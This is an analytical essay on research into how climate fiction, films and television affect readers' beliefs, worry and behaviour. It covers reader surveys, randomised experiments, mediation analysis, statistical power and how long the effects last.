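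The same account also reports that moderately absorbed viewers were *less* motivated to act than people who had never seen the film, and less confident that they could do anything useful. Merry and Payne suggest that below some threshold of absorption, viewers stay in touch with their existing beliefs and argue with the film's message. That is possible, but the same pattern could appear even if the film had no effect. Suppose viewers and non-viewers both average 3 out of 5 for motivation, with half the viewers at 4 and half at 2. If the motivated half get absorbed and the others don't, the absorbed viewers will average 4 and the rest 2, one point above and one point below non-viewers.

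Merry and Payne accounted for party, but a Republican who already trusted climate scientists was probably more likely to enjoy the film than one who didn't. Surveys also disagree about the film's effect. In *Did Don't Look Up cause more people to look up?*, John Marshall and Jessica Lu report a survey for the campaign group Potential Energy with more than 2,700 responses. They say that Republicans who watched the film became 15% less supportive of government action, while independents became 9% more supportive and Democrats barely changed.

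Asking people about their views before and after they watch something helps only partly. UIC Today's *Bringing people together on climate change* describes an experiment with the documentary series *Years of Living Dangerously*, in which a control group watched a film about diseases spreading from animals to people. The most engaged Republicans saw climate change as a greater risk after the episode than before it, so they can't simply have started out more worried. But they may have been the Republicans most willing to change their minds, and that willingness could have led them both to pay close attention and to change their views.

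### Why a mediation analysis doesn't settle it

Researchers often try to confirm how a story changes a belief with a mediation analysis, which is how Gustafson and colleagues identified emotion as a route. The method divides the story's effect into a part that runs through an intermediate step, called the mediator, and a part that doesn't. If the mediator is worry, the researcher estimates the first part by multiplying how much the story raises worry by how much stronger belief is for each extra point of worry among people in the same experimental group.

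Random assignment makes only the first number trustworthy, because nobody was randomly assigned to be more or less worried than others who heard the same thing.

Suppose a radio story raises worry by 1 point and belief in global warming by 0.3 points. The story raises belief only because it contains a fact that listeners hadn't known, and worry has no effect on belief. But people who love the outdoors tend both to worry more and to believe more, whichever story they hear. Suppose that because of them, each extra point of worry goes with 0.3 points of extra belief among people who heard the same story. A researcher who multiplies the story's 1-point effect on worry by 0.3 gets 0.3, which is the story's whole effect on belief, and wrongly concludes that all of it came through worry. A larger sample would make the estimate more precise but wouldn't correct the error.

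Adjusting for love of the outdoors would still not account for traits that nobody measured, as in comparisons of readers with non-readers. The effect may also run from belief to worry, since a listener who has just decided that global warming is real has a new reason to worry. And worry is so close to a sense of risk that using one to explain the other may partly measure the same thing twice. Rahmani and colleagues' meta-analysis excluded studies that reported only a mediation analysis, because such an analysis doesn't show how much the story itself changed people. The same caution applies to the mediation result in the 2020 experiment on climate fiction.

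A better test is to make a randomly chosen group of readers more absorbed than the rest and see whether their beliefs differ. Green and Brock tried this and found it difficult. In their second experiment, they told some students to imagine themselves as Joan, as an actor would, and others to look for words that a nine- or ten-year-old wouldn't understand. The students looking for words were only slightly less absorbed, and several said they had got caught up in the story and forgotten to look. In the third experiment, the acting instructions made no difference.

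The fourth experiment used a less gripping story, "Two Were Left", in which a starving boy and his dog are stranded on the ice and neither can bring himself to kill the other. This time the word hunt reduced the average transportation score, from 64 to 59, and also reduced agreement with beliefs about loyalty and friendship. On a scale from 1 to 7, ordinary readers averaged 4.86 and word hunters 4.65, a *d* of about 0.3. People who had read an unrelated story or none averaged 4.50.

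This is the strongest evidence Green and Brock have that absorption matters, because they assigned readers to the word hunt at random. But the hunt may also have made some readers take in less of the story. Those who hunted for words remembered the story slightly less well and mentioned fewer parts of it when they listed their thoughts. When Green and Brock adjusted for scores on the memory test, the difference in beliefs was no longer statistically significant, although it was when they adjusted for the thought lists instead.

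## Who reads climate fiction and what readers say it did to them

Green and Brock assigned stories to the students in their experiments, but outside a laboratory, a climate novel mostly affects people who choose to read it. In September 2016, Schneider-Mayerson set out to learn who read these novels in the United States and what they thought the books had done to them.

He recruited them through Mechanical Turk, an Amazon service that pays people small sums for online tasks. He asked for anyone who had read at least one of the nineteen works on his list. To check, he asked them to retell the plot in their own words, searched Google for parts of their answers and dropped anyone who had copied. The published results cover 161 American readers.

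Each reader picked one book to write about. In six open questions, Schneider-Mayerson asked why they had chosen it, how they would describe it, what happens in it, what lesson they took from it (if any), how it made them feel and whether they had discussed it with anyone. In a seventh, he asked about their job. Readers also gave their age, politics and concern about climate change, and a random sample of 205 American Mechanical Turk users answered the same background questions. He needed this second group because Mechanical Turk users are younger than Americans in general. Comparing the readers only with national figures would have confused traits of climate fiction readers with traits of people who do paid surveys.

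*Flight Behavior* had the most readers, at 24.2% of the 161 respondents, followed by *The Windup Girl* at 19.3% and Ian McEwan's *Solar* at 14.9%. But only fourteen people chose to write about *Flight Behavior*, so the survey is weak evidence about the influence of any one novel.

### Younger, more liberal and more worried

| | Climate fiction readers (161) | Mechanical Turk sample (205) | United States, 2016 |
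|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 18 to 34 | 62.1% | 38.5% | 23.4% |
| Liberal or very liberal | 50.1% | 39.5% | 25% |
| Concerned about climate change "a great deal" or "a fair amount" | 72.3% | 57.4% | about 64% |

Readers were also less likely to call themselves conservative, at 17.1% against 29.5% of the sample.

The age gap is far too large to be due to chance. The other two gaps are less certain because the groups are small. The gap is about 15 percentage points for concern (95% confidence interval roughly 5 to 25) and about 11 points for liberals (almost zero to about 21). The comparison sample presumably included people who seldom read novels, so part of each gap may be a difference between novel readers and everyone else that has nothing to do with the climate.

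Schneider-Mayerson used these figures to estimate the share of climate fiction readers nationwide who were concerned about climate change. He multiplied the national share of concerned people, 64%, by 72.3/57.4 and got 80.6%. This is slightly too high, because the same method puts the unconcerned share at 36% × 27.7/42.6, or 23.4%, and the two add up to 104%. Scaling them to total 100% gives about 77% concerned. Either way, roughly a fifth or a quarter of readers were not especially worried about climate change, which is more than the phrase "preaching to the choir" suggests.

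### Did the books make them worried?

About 116 of the 161 readers were concerned, roughly 24 more than if they had been only as worried as the comparison sample. Reading the novels may have made all 24 worried, or all 24 may have been worried already and picked up a climate novel for that reason. Perhaps ten became worried through reading and the other fourteen already were. Reading could even have reduced concern, if 34 extra worried readers chose the novels and ten then stopped worrying. Schneider-Mayerson would have got the same 72.3% in every case, because he had not surveyed readers before they read the novels.

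Other evidence suggests that self-selection accounts for much of the gap. Readers of climate fiction are younger and more liberal than other people, and they probably were before they started reading it. Both traits usually go with more concern about the climate. Schneider-Mayerson also concludes that self-selection matters, and many of his respondents told him they had been worried for years.

Loyalty to an author may be one way around the problem, because it can lead readers to a climate novel they weren't looking for. In the 2016 survey, which let readers give more than one reason for choosing a book, 44.1% said someone had recommended it, 35.4% that they enjoyed similar books, 27.3% that they had read the author before and 26.7% that they had seen a good review. Twelve of the fourteen readers who wrote about *Flight Behavior* bought it partly because they had read Kingsolver's earlier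 novels.

Only 2.5% had read their book for a class. Much public discussion of climate fiction has been about teaching it, and Schneider-Mayerson warns against generalising from classrooms, where teachers also lead discussions and set written work on the book. Yet according to *Between the Covers and Beyond the Page*, a 2025 University of Waterloo dissertation that drew on virtual book clubs, most of the evidence that climate novels influence readers comes from classrooms and traditional literary scholarship.

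### Would people who avoid the subject read a novel about it?

Some people avoid climate news because it upsets them, not because they think climate change is a hoax. A novel might suit them better than a factual book, because they can feel frightened while knowing that the events are invented, and a novelist is unlikely to tell them to stop flying. Distance from the events would then help these readers, although construal level theory treats distance as an obstacle.

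Winkler and Appel (2025), in *Approaching climate change through fiction?*, ran two experiments in Germany, with 157 and 506 participants. To measure how people habitually deal with threats, they asked participants to imagine eight situations, such as sitting in a car with a reckless driver, and tick what they would do. Watching the road counted towards a vigilance score, and trying to relax and not look counted towards an avoidance score. Participants then read the back-cover summaries of ten real books about climate change and the environment, five labelled as fiction and five as non-fiction, and rated their interest in each from 1 to 6.

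Avoidant people were less interested in the books overall, as the researchers had predicted. But participants on average preferred the non-fiction, by about a quarter of a point in both experiments. In the first, people low in avoidance preferred it by about 0.4 points, while those high in avoidance had no clear preference. In the second, larger experiment, even people high in avoidance leaned slightly towards non-fiction, and the preference was too small to detect only among the most avoidant.

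People who avoid threats were less interested in climate books than other people were, but the gap was smaller for fiction than for non-fiction, mainly because fiction interested other people less to begin with. Winkler and Appel conclude that climate fiction doesn't seem to be a better way to reach avoiders, though they see tentative support for the idea that avoidance affects interest in fiction less. They had also expected vigilant people to be more interested in climate books, but found them less interested.

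These are ratings of blurbs, and a person who gives a blurb 5 out of 6 may never buy the book. The fiction and non-fiction also had different authors, plots and subjects, and the fiction blurbs described looming catastrophe or a ruined world. A novel might have been rated higher if its blurb had been hopeful or had not mentioned the climate. The second possibility matters more for reaching people who avoid the subject, because they could still enjoy a detective story in which the heat keeps getting worse.

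### What readers remembered

Most of the 161 readers said a book had helped them imagine a possible future. An IT administrator in Tennessee had read *The Collapse of Western Civilization*, Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway's imaginary history in which a future Chinese historian explains what went wrong. He already knew the science, but told Schneider-Mayerson it had been "more theoretical before". Six years after reading Matthew Glass's thriller *Ultimatum*, a nurse in Florida could still describe the people in it living on higher ground.

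Novels also drew attention to consequences readers hadn't considered. A lawyer remembered the scene in *Flight Behavior* where the heroine hears dying butterflies falling, and said she had seldom thought about what warming does to insects. A public health administrator in Virginia had seen climate change as an environmental problem until she read Maggie Gee's *The Ice People*, set in a Britain entering a new ice age. Afterwards she thought climate change could also alter relations between men and women and between classes. A few readers said a book had made them aware of slow decline, although one of them, a court clerk, wrongly believed the oceans were warming by a degree every year.

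People who already cared about the climate tended to say that a novel had strengthened or revived their concern. An art teacher in Pennsylvania said that *The Windup Girl* had "reignited concerns that I had let go idle". A professor in New York said that *Flight Behavior* had changed none of her opinions but had brought the subject closer to the front of her mind. A survey with a single question about belief would miss both effects, because neither reader's view of the facts had changed.

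Some readers reported no effect. One said Kim Stanley Robinson's *Forty Signs of Rain* left him feeling "that would suck, but it'll probably never happen". Answers like this make the others slightly easier to trust, because they show that not everyone was trying to tell the researcher what he wanted to hear.

Still, such answers are weak evidence of change. A reader who says a book made her more aware has to remember how aware she was before, perhaps years earlier, and people often misremember their old opinions as closer to their present ones. She also has to separate the novel's influence from that of the storms, elections and news reports since. The nurse's detailed memory of *Ultimatum* is good evidence that its images stayed with him, but not that his beliefs would have been different without them.

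The recruitment method probably also favoured books that had made an impression. Anyone who gave up on a climate novel early, or finished it and forgot the plot, couldn't have passed the test for taking part. Participants could also choose which book to discuss, and they probably chose the one they remembered best.

*The role climate fiction can play in affecting readers climate change emotions*, a student thesis at the University of Twente, found a similar mixture of responses in interviews with 30 readers. Its themes include greater awareness, stronger negative feelings and motivation to act, but also limited influence. Interviews let readers explain themselves more fully than questionnaires do, but both rely on memory and self-report.

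### How the books made them feel

Schneider-Mayerson classified only 26% of the answers to "How did this book make you feel?" as even remotely positive, and that figure includes mixed answers, which he counted as both positive and negative. A homemaker in Oregon, for example, found the global warming in *Flight Behavior* stressful but its heroine's story encouraging. Most of the positive responses seemed to come from readers who, like the homemaker, identified with a resilient character.

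The negative answers were more intense. T. C. Boyle's *A Friend of the Earth* left readers "helpless", "incredibly sad" and "guilty", and *The Collapse of Western Civilization* left them angry or depressed. A technician in Florida said of *Ultimatum* that if such a future is inevitable, "maybe we're the type of species that deserves it". A manager in New York who had lived through Hurricane Sandy concluded from a novel about a flooded Manhattan that climate change might be too big to solve.

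Schneider-Mayerson describes the readers' emotions as demobilising, but his survey can't establish that. He asked how the books had made people feel, and a reader who finishes a book miserable can still take action afterwards. An experiment would be needed to test whether fear and sadness discourage action, since these readers might have been equally inactive after a cheerful book.

### Why most conservatives were unmoved

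George Marshall predicted in 2014 that unconvinced readers would treat climate fiction as proof that the problem was invented. Most conservatives in the survey responded much as he expected, though they dismissed the books in several different ways.

Some readers thought the story too extreme. A woman in Missouri who read Antti Tuomainen's *The Healer*, a crime novel set in a collapsing Helsinki, found much of it ridiculous and said it reinforced her low opinion of politicians who warn about the climate. A bank teller in Mississippi pointed out that *Back to the Garden*, a tour of North America after a collapse, was only fiction. Others objected to the source. An administrator in Pennsylvania enjoyed *Flight Behavior* but suspected that Kingsolver, "a well-known climate change alarmist", had exaggerated the danger to the butterflies. A Catholic reader in Vermont called *Forty Signs of Rain*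 a joke because God had promised not to flood the earth again.

A marketing designer in Arkansas found the drought in *The Water Knife* plausible, and it made her anxious. But she reasoned that she was in less danger because she lived in the mid-South.

In Green and Brock's experiments, it made no difference whether students thought a story was fiction. The bank teller's answer suggests that it can matter when the reader already has a view to defend, though she might have found a reason to reject a newspaper report too. Conservatives were not the only readers who discounted fiction, as a liberal accountant from New Jersey also claimed not to use it to form a view of the world.

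A few conservatives were more receptive. A man in Washington found *The Collapse of Western Civilization* so believable that he hated discussing it. A librarian in Connecticut said that reading about the events in Saci Lloyd's *The Carbon Diaries: 2015*, a young adult novel about carbon rationing in England, made them seem "more concrete and more possible", as the simulation heuristic would predict. But the sample included only about 28 conservatives (17.1% of 161), spread over many books, so "most conservatives" here means a couple of dozen people at most. They had also all read a climate novel, and conservatives who never would may be harder to persuade.

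### Conversations and shopping bags

Almost half of the readers (48.4%) had discussed the book with friends or family, and the conversation often turned to climate change. An educator in Arizona talked about *The Collapse of Western Civilization* with an older friend who was less worried than he was, and they moved on to damage to the Great Barrier Reef and the Deepwater Horizon oil spill. This is the kind of conversation Milkoreit hoped popular stories would start. It is also fairly rare. A 2016 survey found that 57% of Americans who were interested in global warming rarely or never discussed it with people close to them. The two percentages aren't directly comparable, because someone can discuss a novel like *Solar* without discussing climate change.

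Readers who described changes in their own behaviour mostly described small, private ones. A teacher in Texas said that *Flight Behavior* had made her reconsider her values and priorities, but she reported only one action on the climate: "We started using recyclable shopping bags right after I read this book." A young woman in Louisiana, almost panicked by *The Water Knife*, listed more changes than most readers. She said she had begun to use less water, shop differently, drive or fly less and eat less meat, but she hadn't started to vote on the issue or joined a protest.

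Other readers thought about their own survival. A research chemist in Illinois said that *The Healer* had made her think about how she could prepare now to survive in a world like the book's, and that she had talked about it with her family.

Schneider-Mayerson attributes the weak response to the culture around the books. He argues that a novel can make readers want to act, but they then do whatever they have already heard is helpful, and for decades Americans have heard about bags and recycling. He recommends that authors show characters taking more effective action. This might help some readers, but the chemist who read *The Healer* still thought about her own survival, even though he names it as one of four novels on his list that depict political responses in detail. One reader's response can't refute the idea, but it does show that readers don't always follow a political example in a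 story.

### *The Water Knife* and its unintended lessons

In January 2018 Schneider-Mayerson ran a second survey on Mechanical Turk, this time about a single novel, Bacigalupi's *The Water Knife*. It is set a few decades from now in an American Southwest under permanent drought. States have closed their borders to each other, refugees from Texas crowd into a collapsing Phoenix, and the rich live in self-sufficient towers with plenty of water. The title refers to Angel Velasquez, who ruthlessly secures water for his employers in Las Vegas.

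The study in the resulting 2020 article included 86 American readers of the novel and 183 Americans who read fiction regularly, according to the summary on Empirical Ecocriticism, the research field's website. This comparison group is better than the first survey's because it leaves out people who don't read novels. Schneider-Mayerson also partly addressed self-selection. He told Brady, in *An Interview with Author and Scholar Matthew Schneider-Mayerson*, that he had shown the comparison group the book's cover, a description and a blurb and asked whether they were likely to read it. He could then compare actual readers with people who had not read the book but said they were likely to.

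The main question was "Picture the people most affected by climate change. What do they look like?" He invented it because pollsters had no standard measure of whether people know that climate change harms some groups more than others. Some respondents described people who were poor or otherwise disadvantaged, while others said that everyone would suffer alike. After he set aside empty answers and those that gave only physical descriptions, readers of the novel showed significantly more awareness of climate injustice than non-readers.

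Using likely readers as the comparison group makes this result more convincing than a plain comparison would, but the study still isn't an experiment. Someone who says she would read a thriller after seeing its cover may differ in politics or reading habits from someone who bought it two years ago. The readers also answered questions about *The Water Knife*. If those came before the question about victims, some readers may have described the book's characters, which would show that they remembered the book, not that it had changed how they thought about real people.

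The novel also seemed to attract more moderates and conservatives than other climate fiction, according to Schneider-Mayerson, perhaps because it is a violent thriller whose chapters all end on cliffhangers. It led a wide range of readers to identify with climate migrants. Two of its three main characters are migrants, and the three differ in age, sex and social position, so readers had several people to sympathise with.

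Yet the violence in the same story left some readers afraid of such people. A cashier in Erie, Pennsylvania, who described himself as very liberal, said the story taught him to value what he has. He wrote that he wastes water every day without thinking of people who have none, and then imagined what they would do to him for an hour's access to it. "That thought frightens me," he wrote. He understood that water is unequally shared, as Bacigalupi presumably hoped, but this made him feel threatened by people who have less.

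Other readers also related the story to their own lives. Some were troubled by the contrast between the refugees and the rich in their towers, but just as many felt grateful for their own comfortable lives. Both liberals and conservatives found support in the novel for the view that people are basically selfish. Trusting a stranger can get a character killed in Bacigalupi's Phoenix, so this reading is reasonable, even if he meant the book as a warning about what will happen if nobody acts.

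Schneider-Mayerson, in his interview with Brady, worries that such stories could build support for leaving the victims of climate change to suffer, or even for ecofascism, an authoritarian politics that justifies excluding or harming people in the name of protecting nature. Some readers in the survey felt fear, but their answers don't show that they became more hostile to immigration. A reader can fear desperate people and still want the government to help them before they become desperate. The answers are better evidence that an author can't control which lesson readers take from a story.

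Schneider-Mayerson also asked both groups to rank eleven responses to climate change from most effective (1) to least effective (11). Readers ranked recycling first, with an average of 3.7, followed by driving less (5.0), rewarding companies that reduce global warming (5.2) and voting on the issue (5.7). Flying less averaged 6.4, joining protests 6.9 and having a smaller family 7.4. He considers this order remarkably at odds with research by Seth Wynes and Kimberly Nicholas on which personal choices cut emissions most. The comparison group's rankings were similar, so they give no sign that readers had learned from the novel which responses are effective.

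Recycling was also the only action that ranked far ahead of the rest. If everyone had ranked the eleven actions at random, each would have had an average rank of 6, and voting did only slightly better.

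## How large the effect of a story is and how long it lasts

The readers in Schneider-Mayerson's surveys had chosen their own books. *Environmental Literature as Persuasion* (Schneider-Mayerson, Gustafson and colleagues, 2020) was the first study to assign climate fiction to readers at random. It also questioned them again a month later, which studies of climate stories rarely do.

### The first experiment on climate fiction

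Schneider-Mayerson ran the experiment with five social scientists who study climate communication, most of them at Yale. *Cli-fi videos can increase charitable donations* reports in its literature review that the sample was 1,671 Americans. All of them were Concerned or Cautious, the two groups next to Alarmed in the Six Americas scheme, and Grist reported that they were interested in reading fiction.

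The researchers randomly assigned each person one of three short stories to read online. Paolo Bacigalupi's "The Tamarisk Hunter" is set in a future American Southwest ruined by drought. Helen Simpson's "In-Flight Entertainment" is set in the present and follows a conversation on a plane between a rich businessman and a former climate scientist. The control group read David Foster Wallace's "Good People", which is about a young couple facing an unplanned pregnancy and has nothing to do with the climate (Małecki and Schneider-Mayerson, *Evaluating the Influence of Environmental Literature*).

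Immediately after reading either climate story, people were more worried about global warming than the control group and thought it more important. They also expected it to do more harm to themselves and to future generations, and were more inclined to believe that it would lead to droughts, natural disasters, poverty and refugees. Empirical Ecocriticism's *Article on the First Experimental Test of the Effects of Reading Climate Fiction* reports that many of these effects were partly explained by readers' absorption in the story (transportation) and identification with its characters, but this claim is weaker than the others because it rests on a mediation analysis.

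Both comparisons use the same control story, "Good People". If that story made climate change seem less pressing than problems closer to home, both climate stories would look more effective than they were.

Restricting the sample to the Concerned and the Cautious was sensible, because these people had room to become more worried and were not committed to rejecting the message. They also made up about 46% of Americans in Yale's autumn 2024 survey. But the experiment didn't test how the stories would affect the Alarmed, who probably buy a good share of climate novels, or the Doubtful and Dismissive, whom campaigners would most like to persuade.

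### How small is small?

The abstract describes the effects as "small but significant". Schneider-Mayerson later wrote that they were "small to medium in size", which by the usual benchmarks would mean a *d* between 0.2 and 0.5. Both descriptions could be accurate if some effects were larger than others.

Sampling only Concerned and Cautious people probably makes the effects look a little larger in these units, because their answers vary less than the whole public's would. If the standard deviation of worry were 1.5 across the whole country and 1.0 among these two groups, a rise of 0.3 points would be a *d* of 0.2 for the country but 0.3 for the sample.

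Effects of about this size are normal for a single message about the climate. *Divergence between predicted and actual perception of climate information* describes an experiment in which 935 climate sceptics each read one newspaper article, either on climate change or on something else. The climate articles raised sceptics' belief that the problem was urgent by 0.23 standard deviations. But an equally weighted index of beliefs, policy support, actions and a donation rose by only 0.07.

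The size of an effect therefore depends a good deal on what researchers measure. Powdthavee, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2026) gave 1,654 American parents either a factual climate report or an AI-generated letter from someone in the future. The letters increased parents' empathic concern for future generations but had no detectable effect on their support for climate policies. Schneider-Mayerson and his colleagues found effects on beliefs, worry and perceived importance, but readers' support for a carbon tax may not change as much.

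Some stories have much larger effects. Page, Ruebeck and Walsh (2023), in *The narrative of policy change*, showed people a short fictional film about climate campaigners, loosely presented as the backstory to the Inflation Reduction Act, the American climate law of 2022. The film made viewers believe more strongly that the government responds to citizens, an effect of half a standard deviation. It dramatised exactly that belief, which many viewers had probably given little thought. A short story about drought addresses the importance of global warming less directly, and a reader who has been hearing about global warming for twenty years is probably harder to persuade.

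### Why the two stories did about equally well

Schneider-Mayerson was somewhat surprised that two such different stories had similar effects. Critics often argue about whether dystopian or realistic stories help the climate cause more, but here the choice seemed to make little difference.

That result is imprecise, however. A difference between two stories is harder to detect than a difference between a story and no story, because both stories moved people in the same direction. If the researchers split the sample evenly, each group had about 557 people, and the margin of error for comparing the two climate stories was about ±0.12. If one story had an effect of 0.25 and the other 0.15, the experiment would probably have shown no significant difference.

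The result is also a poor test of the two ideas about distance. Construal level theory predicts a larger effect for Simpson's story because it is set in the present, while the simulation heuristic predicts a larger effect for Bacigalupi's because it lets readers picture a particular disaster. If both ideas are right, the two effects may have cancelled out. The stories also differ in plot, tone and author, any of which could have hidden an effect of the setting.

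### What the one-month retest shows

When the researchers questioned readers again after a month, the effects had "diminished to statistical nonsignificance". This doesn't show that the effect of climate fiction lasts a month. The researchers didn't question anyone in between, so most of it may have gone within two days.

The opposite mistake is to conclude that the effect was zero after a month. Whether a retest can detect what is left of an effect depends on how many people take part. For two equal groups, the number needed in each is about

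*n* ≈ 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / *d*² ≈ 15.7 / *d*²

The 1.96 comes from the usual standard of significance, and the 0.84 from wanting an 80% chance of detecting a real effect. The formula gives about 390 people per group for a *d* of 0.2 and 1,570 for a *d* of 0.1. Because *d* is squared, an effect that has halved takes four times as many people to detect. A follow-up, however, always has fewer people than the original experiment.

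The table applies this to an experiment with 1,671 people in three equal groups. It shows the chance that a simple comparison of one story group with the control group would be statistically significant at the retest, both if everyone came back and if 60% did. The 60% is only an illustration.

| Effect that remains after a month (*d*) | Chance of detecting it if all 557 per group return | Chance if 60% return (334 per group) |
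|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 13% | 10% |
| 0.10 | 39% | 25% |
| 0.15 | 71% | 49% |
| 0.20 | 92% | 73% |
| 0.25 | 99% | 90% |

If the stories had a small initial effect (0.2) and half of it lasted, the researchers would probably have missed it, even if every participant had returned for the retest. If the initial effect was medium (0.5) and half of it lasted, they would very probably have found it. The retest is therefore good evidence that half of a medium effect did not last, but weak evidence about whether half of a small one did.

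Combining the two climate groups would raise the chance of detecting a *d* of 0.1 to about 49% if every participant returned and 32% if 60% did. The researchers also measured several outcomes, none of which was still significant. If half the effect had survived on all of them, one or two should have had a fair chance of reaching significance. But someone who is still worried about global warming will usually still think it important, so several outcomes provide far less evidence than the same number of separate experiments would.

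If 334 people per group return and the researchers find a remaining effect of 0.05, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.10 to 0.20. That range includes both no effect and an effect as large as many short stories have on the first day.

An effect that was significant on the first day and not on the thirtieth hasn't necessarily faded. With 557 people per group, a *d* of 0.12 is significant and a *d* of 0.11 isn't, but that difference is too small to count as fading. Researchers need to test whether the later effect is smaller than the earlier one. The word "diminished" in the abstract indicates that the estimates did fall, and other research on persuasion would lead us to expect fading. It is reasonable to believe that most of the effect had gone by the thirtieth day, but we don't know how much was left or when the rest disappeared.

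### A television drama after ten days

A later experiment helps show how long the effect lasts. The preprint *Climate Fiction, Real Impact* tested an episode of *Madam Secretary*, an American political drama, in a randomised trial with 1,014 people. In the episode, a "super typhoon" is about to destroy the island nation of Nauru, and the US Secretary of State must work out how to evacuate and resettle its whole population.

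The researchers asked about climate beliefs and attitudes four times: before the episode, immediately after it, 3 to 5 days later and 7 to 10 days later. The questions included belief in climate change, support for government action and whether people thought others were acting. The episode raised several of these measures. The gains tended to shrink over time, but many remained at the last measurement.

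*Small Screen, Big Impact*, a summary for campaigners by Tiwathia, Thulin and colleagues at the conservation organisation Rare, says that many of the changes lasted "even two weeks after viewing". The preprint's last measurement was 7 to 10 days after viewing, so it supports a claim of about 10 days at most.

Asking people's views before the episode made the trial more sensitive than its size suggests. Most of the variation in people's answers comes from lasting differences between them, such as their politics, and researchers can subtract much of it if they know each person's earlier answers. If answers before and after have a correlation of 0.8, a trial needs only 36% as many people (1 − 0.8²), so about 565 per group could be enough instead of 1,570. A one-month follow-up designed this way could detect effects that a simple comparison of averages would miss.

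However, each questionnaire may have reminded viewers of the typhoon, so the effect might fade faster in people who watch the episode without being surveyed afterward. Comparing the viewers in the study with the control group doesn't remove this problem, because the control group answered the same questions but had no climate episode to be reminded of.

The two experiments are easy to reconcile. If an effect starts at 0.2 and halves every week, it is 0.1 after a week, which a sensitive study might still find, and about 0.01 after 30 days, which no study of a realistic size would. Other rates of decline would also fit, and a television episode may have a different effect from a short story. But both results are what we would expect if the effect of a single story mostly fades within days or weeks.

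### Follow-ups of films and a book

Studies of longer works have weaker methods but mostly similar results. *The Day After Tomorrow* (2004) is a Hollywood disaster film in which climate change brings on a new ice age within days. Lahtinen and Löytty review the audience research, including a 2004 study by Leiserowitz and a 2006 study by Lowe and colleagues. After seeing the film, viewers were more aware of climate change, more afraid of its consequences and more motivated to act. Some Americans also reconsidered their vote in that year's presidential election. But viewers' worry soon gave way to everyday concerns.

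Lowe and colleagues also found that some viewers thought events like those in the film were less likely after watching it, because they had trouble telling the science from the invention. The simulation heuristic would predict the reverse, since a frozen New York must be easier to imagine after seeing one. Perhaps seeing an event on screen makes it seem more likely only if what is shown seems possible.

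These viewers chose to see the film and were not assigned to it by a researcher. It was heavily advertised and journalists were discussing it at length, so this publicity may have influenced them too, and some of the later decline may reflect the end of the publicity.

In *The Age of Stupid* (2009), a survivor in the ruined world of 2055 looks through real documentary footage from the 2000s and asks why people did nothing. Rachel Howell questioned British viewers before the film, straight after it and again 10 to 14 weeks later. They were more concerned about climate change and more motivated to act straight after the film, but not at the follow-up. The study had no control group, and its viewers were unusually worried before the film began, which left little room for a lasting rise.

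Documentaries show a similar pattern. *Cli-fi videos can increase charitable donations* cites a 2011 study by Jacobsen, who found that Al Gore's *An Inconvenient Truth* affected purchases of carbon offsets only briefly.

The best evidence that a whole book can have a lasting effect also comes from non-fiction. Hormes, Rozin and colleagues (2013), in *Reading a Book Can Change Your Mind, But Only Some Changes Last for a Year*, studied American students whose university had asked them to read Michael Pollan's *The Omnivore's Dilemma*, about where food comes from. At first, readers' views about organic food, local produce, meat, corporations and the environmental movement differed substantially from those of students who had not read the book. After a year, most of these differences had disappeared, but readers were still more opposed to government farm subsidies and more likely to think the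 quality of the American food supply was declining.

A year is a long time for a book's effect to last, and this book was much longer than a short story. The students encountered it through a university-wide project, so talks and discussions may have contributed to the effect. They were not randomly assigned to read the book or not, so readers and non-readers may already have differed.

The changes that lasted may have been on subjects where students had no earlier view to return to. Few eighteen-year-olds arrive at university with a view on farm subsidies, so a student who got one from Pollan may have heard little afterwards to change it. Most would already have had some feeling about environmentalism, and friends, news and habit could bring them back to it. If so, worry about global warming should fade quickly, because almost every American adult already has a usual level of worry. A new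 and specific belief, such as that drought could set American states against each other over water, might last longer.

### Can the effect of a story grow?

Some psychologists have found that stories become more persuasive with time, which they call a sleeper effect. The usual explanation is that people remember what they heard and forget why they doubted it. For example, someone reads in a thriller that a medicine is dangerous and doubts it because the book is fiction. Two weeks later, she remembers the claim but not where she read it.

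In *Persuasive Effects of Fictional Narratives Increase Over Time* (2007), Markus Appel and Tobias Richter gave 81 people either a control story or a story whose characters made general claims about the real world, some true and some false. The story with the claims shifted readers' beliefs towards them, and the shift was larger two weeks later than on the day they read it.

If climate fiction worked like this, the 2020 experiment should have found a larger effect at one month than on the first day, but it found a smaller one. One possible reason is that Appel and Richter asked about isolated claims on which few people had firm views, while Schneider-Mayerson's team asked about a subject that people already knew well. Worry may also behave differently from factual belief. A reader can forget that a fact came from a novel and go on believing it, but if she forgets the scene that frightened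 her, she may stop being frightened. Chance is another possibility, since 81 people is a very small sample for measuring how an effect changes.

A sleeper effect also requires readers to discount the story at first because it is fiction. In Green and Brock's experiments, the label "fiction" made no difference to readers' beliefs. If readers never discounted the story, forgetting that it was fiction would not make it more persuasive.

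*Long-term Persuasive Effects in Narrative Communication Research* (Corinna Oschatz and Caroline Marker, 2020) averaged the results of experiments with delayed measurements. Stories were more persuasive than non-narrative messages at first and still had an advantage later, which suggests that their effects don't always vanish. But the analysis is weaker evidence of how much of the original change survived, because it compared stories with other persuasive messages. Most of the experiments were on subjects such as health, where people have less of a political identity to defend than on climate.

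### Would a novel do more than a short story?

Schneider-Mayerson doesn't think the retest should discourage novelists. He told Grist that nobody should expect twenty pages of fiction to have a lifelong effect. He argues that people more often read novels, which give the message more time to sink in. He has also written that the effect of one short story is probably "a lower limit" on climate fiction's effect on readers.

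There are good reasons to expect more from a novel. A reader of *Flight Behavior* spends perhaps ten hours with Dellarobia, usually over many evenings, with days in between to think or talk about the book. People generally remember material better when they meet it in several sittings than all at once. The results for *The Omnivore's Dilemma* fit this argument, though the book isn't fiction.

But a longer story isn't necessarily more persuasive. Lahtinen and Löytty studied about 100 Finnish upper secondary students who read the whole of Itäranta's *Memory of Water*. Many were reluctant to identify with its heroine or feel for her, although some seemed to identify with her drought-stricken world. Many also found natural disasters and a dictatorship in Scandinavia implausible, which seemed to make them less afraid. A longer book gives readers more time to become absorbed, but also more time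 to find things they don't believe, and more chances to stop if they are bored.

"Lower limit" is also too strong, because several features of the experiment probably made its effect larger than it would be in ordinary life. The participants' views had room to change, while many people who choose a climate novel are already Alarmed. Participants also had a reason to pay attention, because researchers had asked them to read the story, and they answered questions minutes after reading it. In Rahmani and colleagues' meta-analysis of radio, television and film, effects were about a third as large in field experiments as in laboratories. A novel read at home could still have a larger effect than a short story read for a survey, but only if its advantages outweighed these differences.

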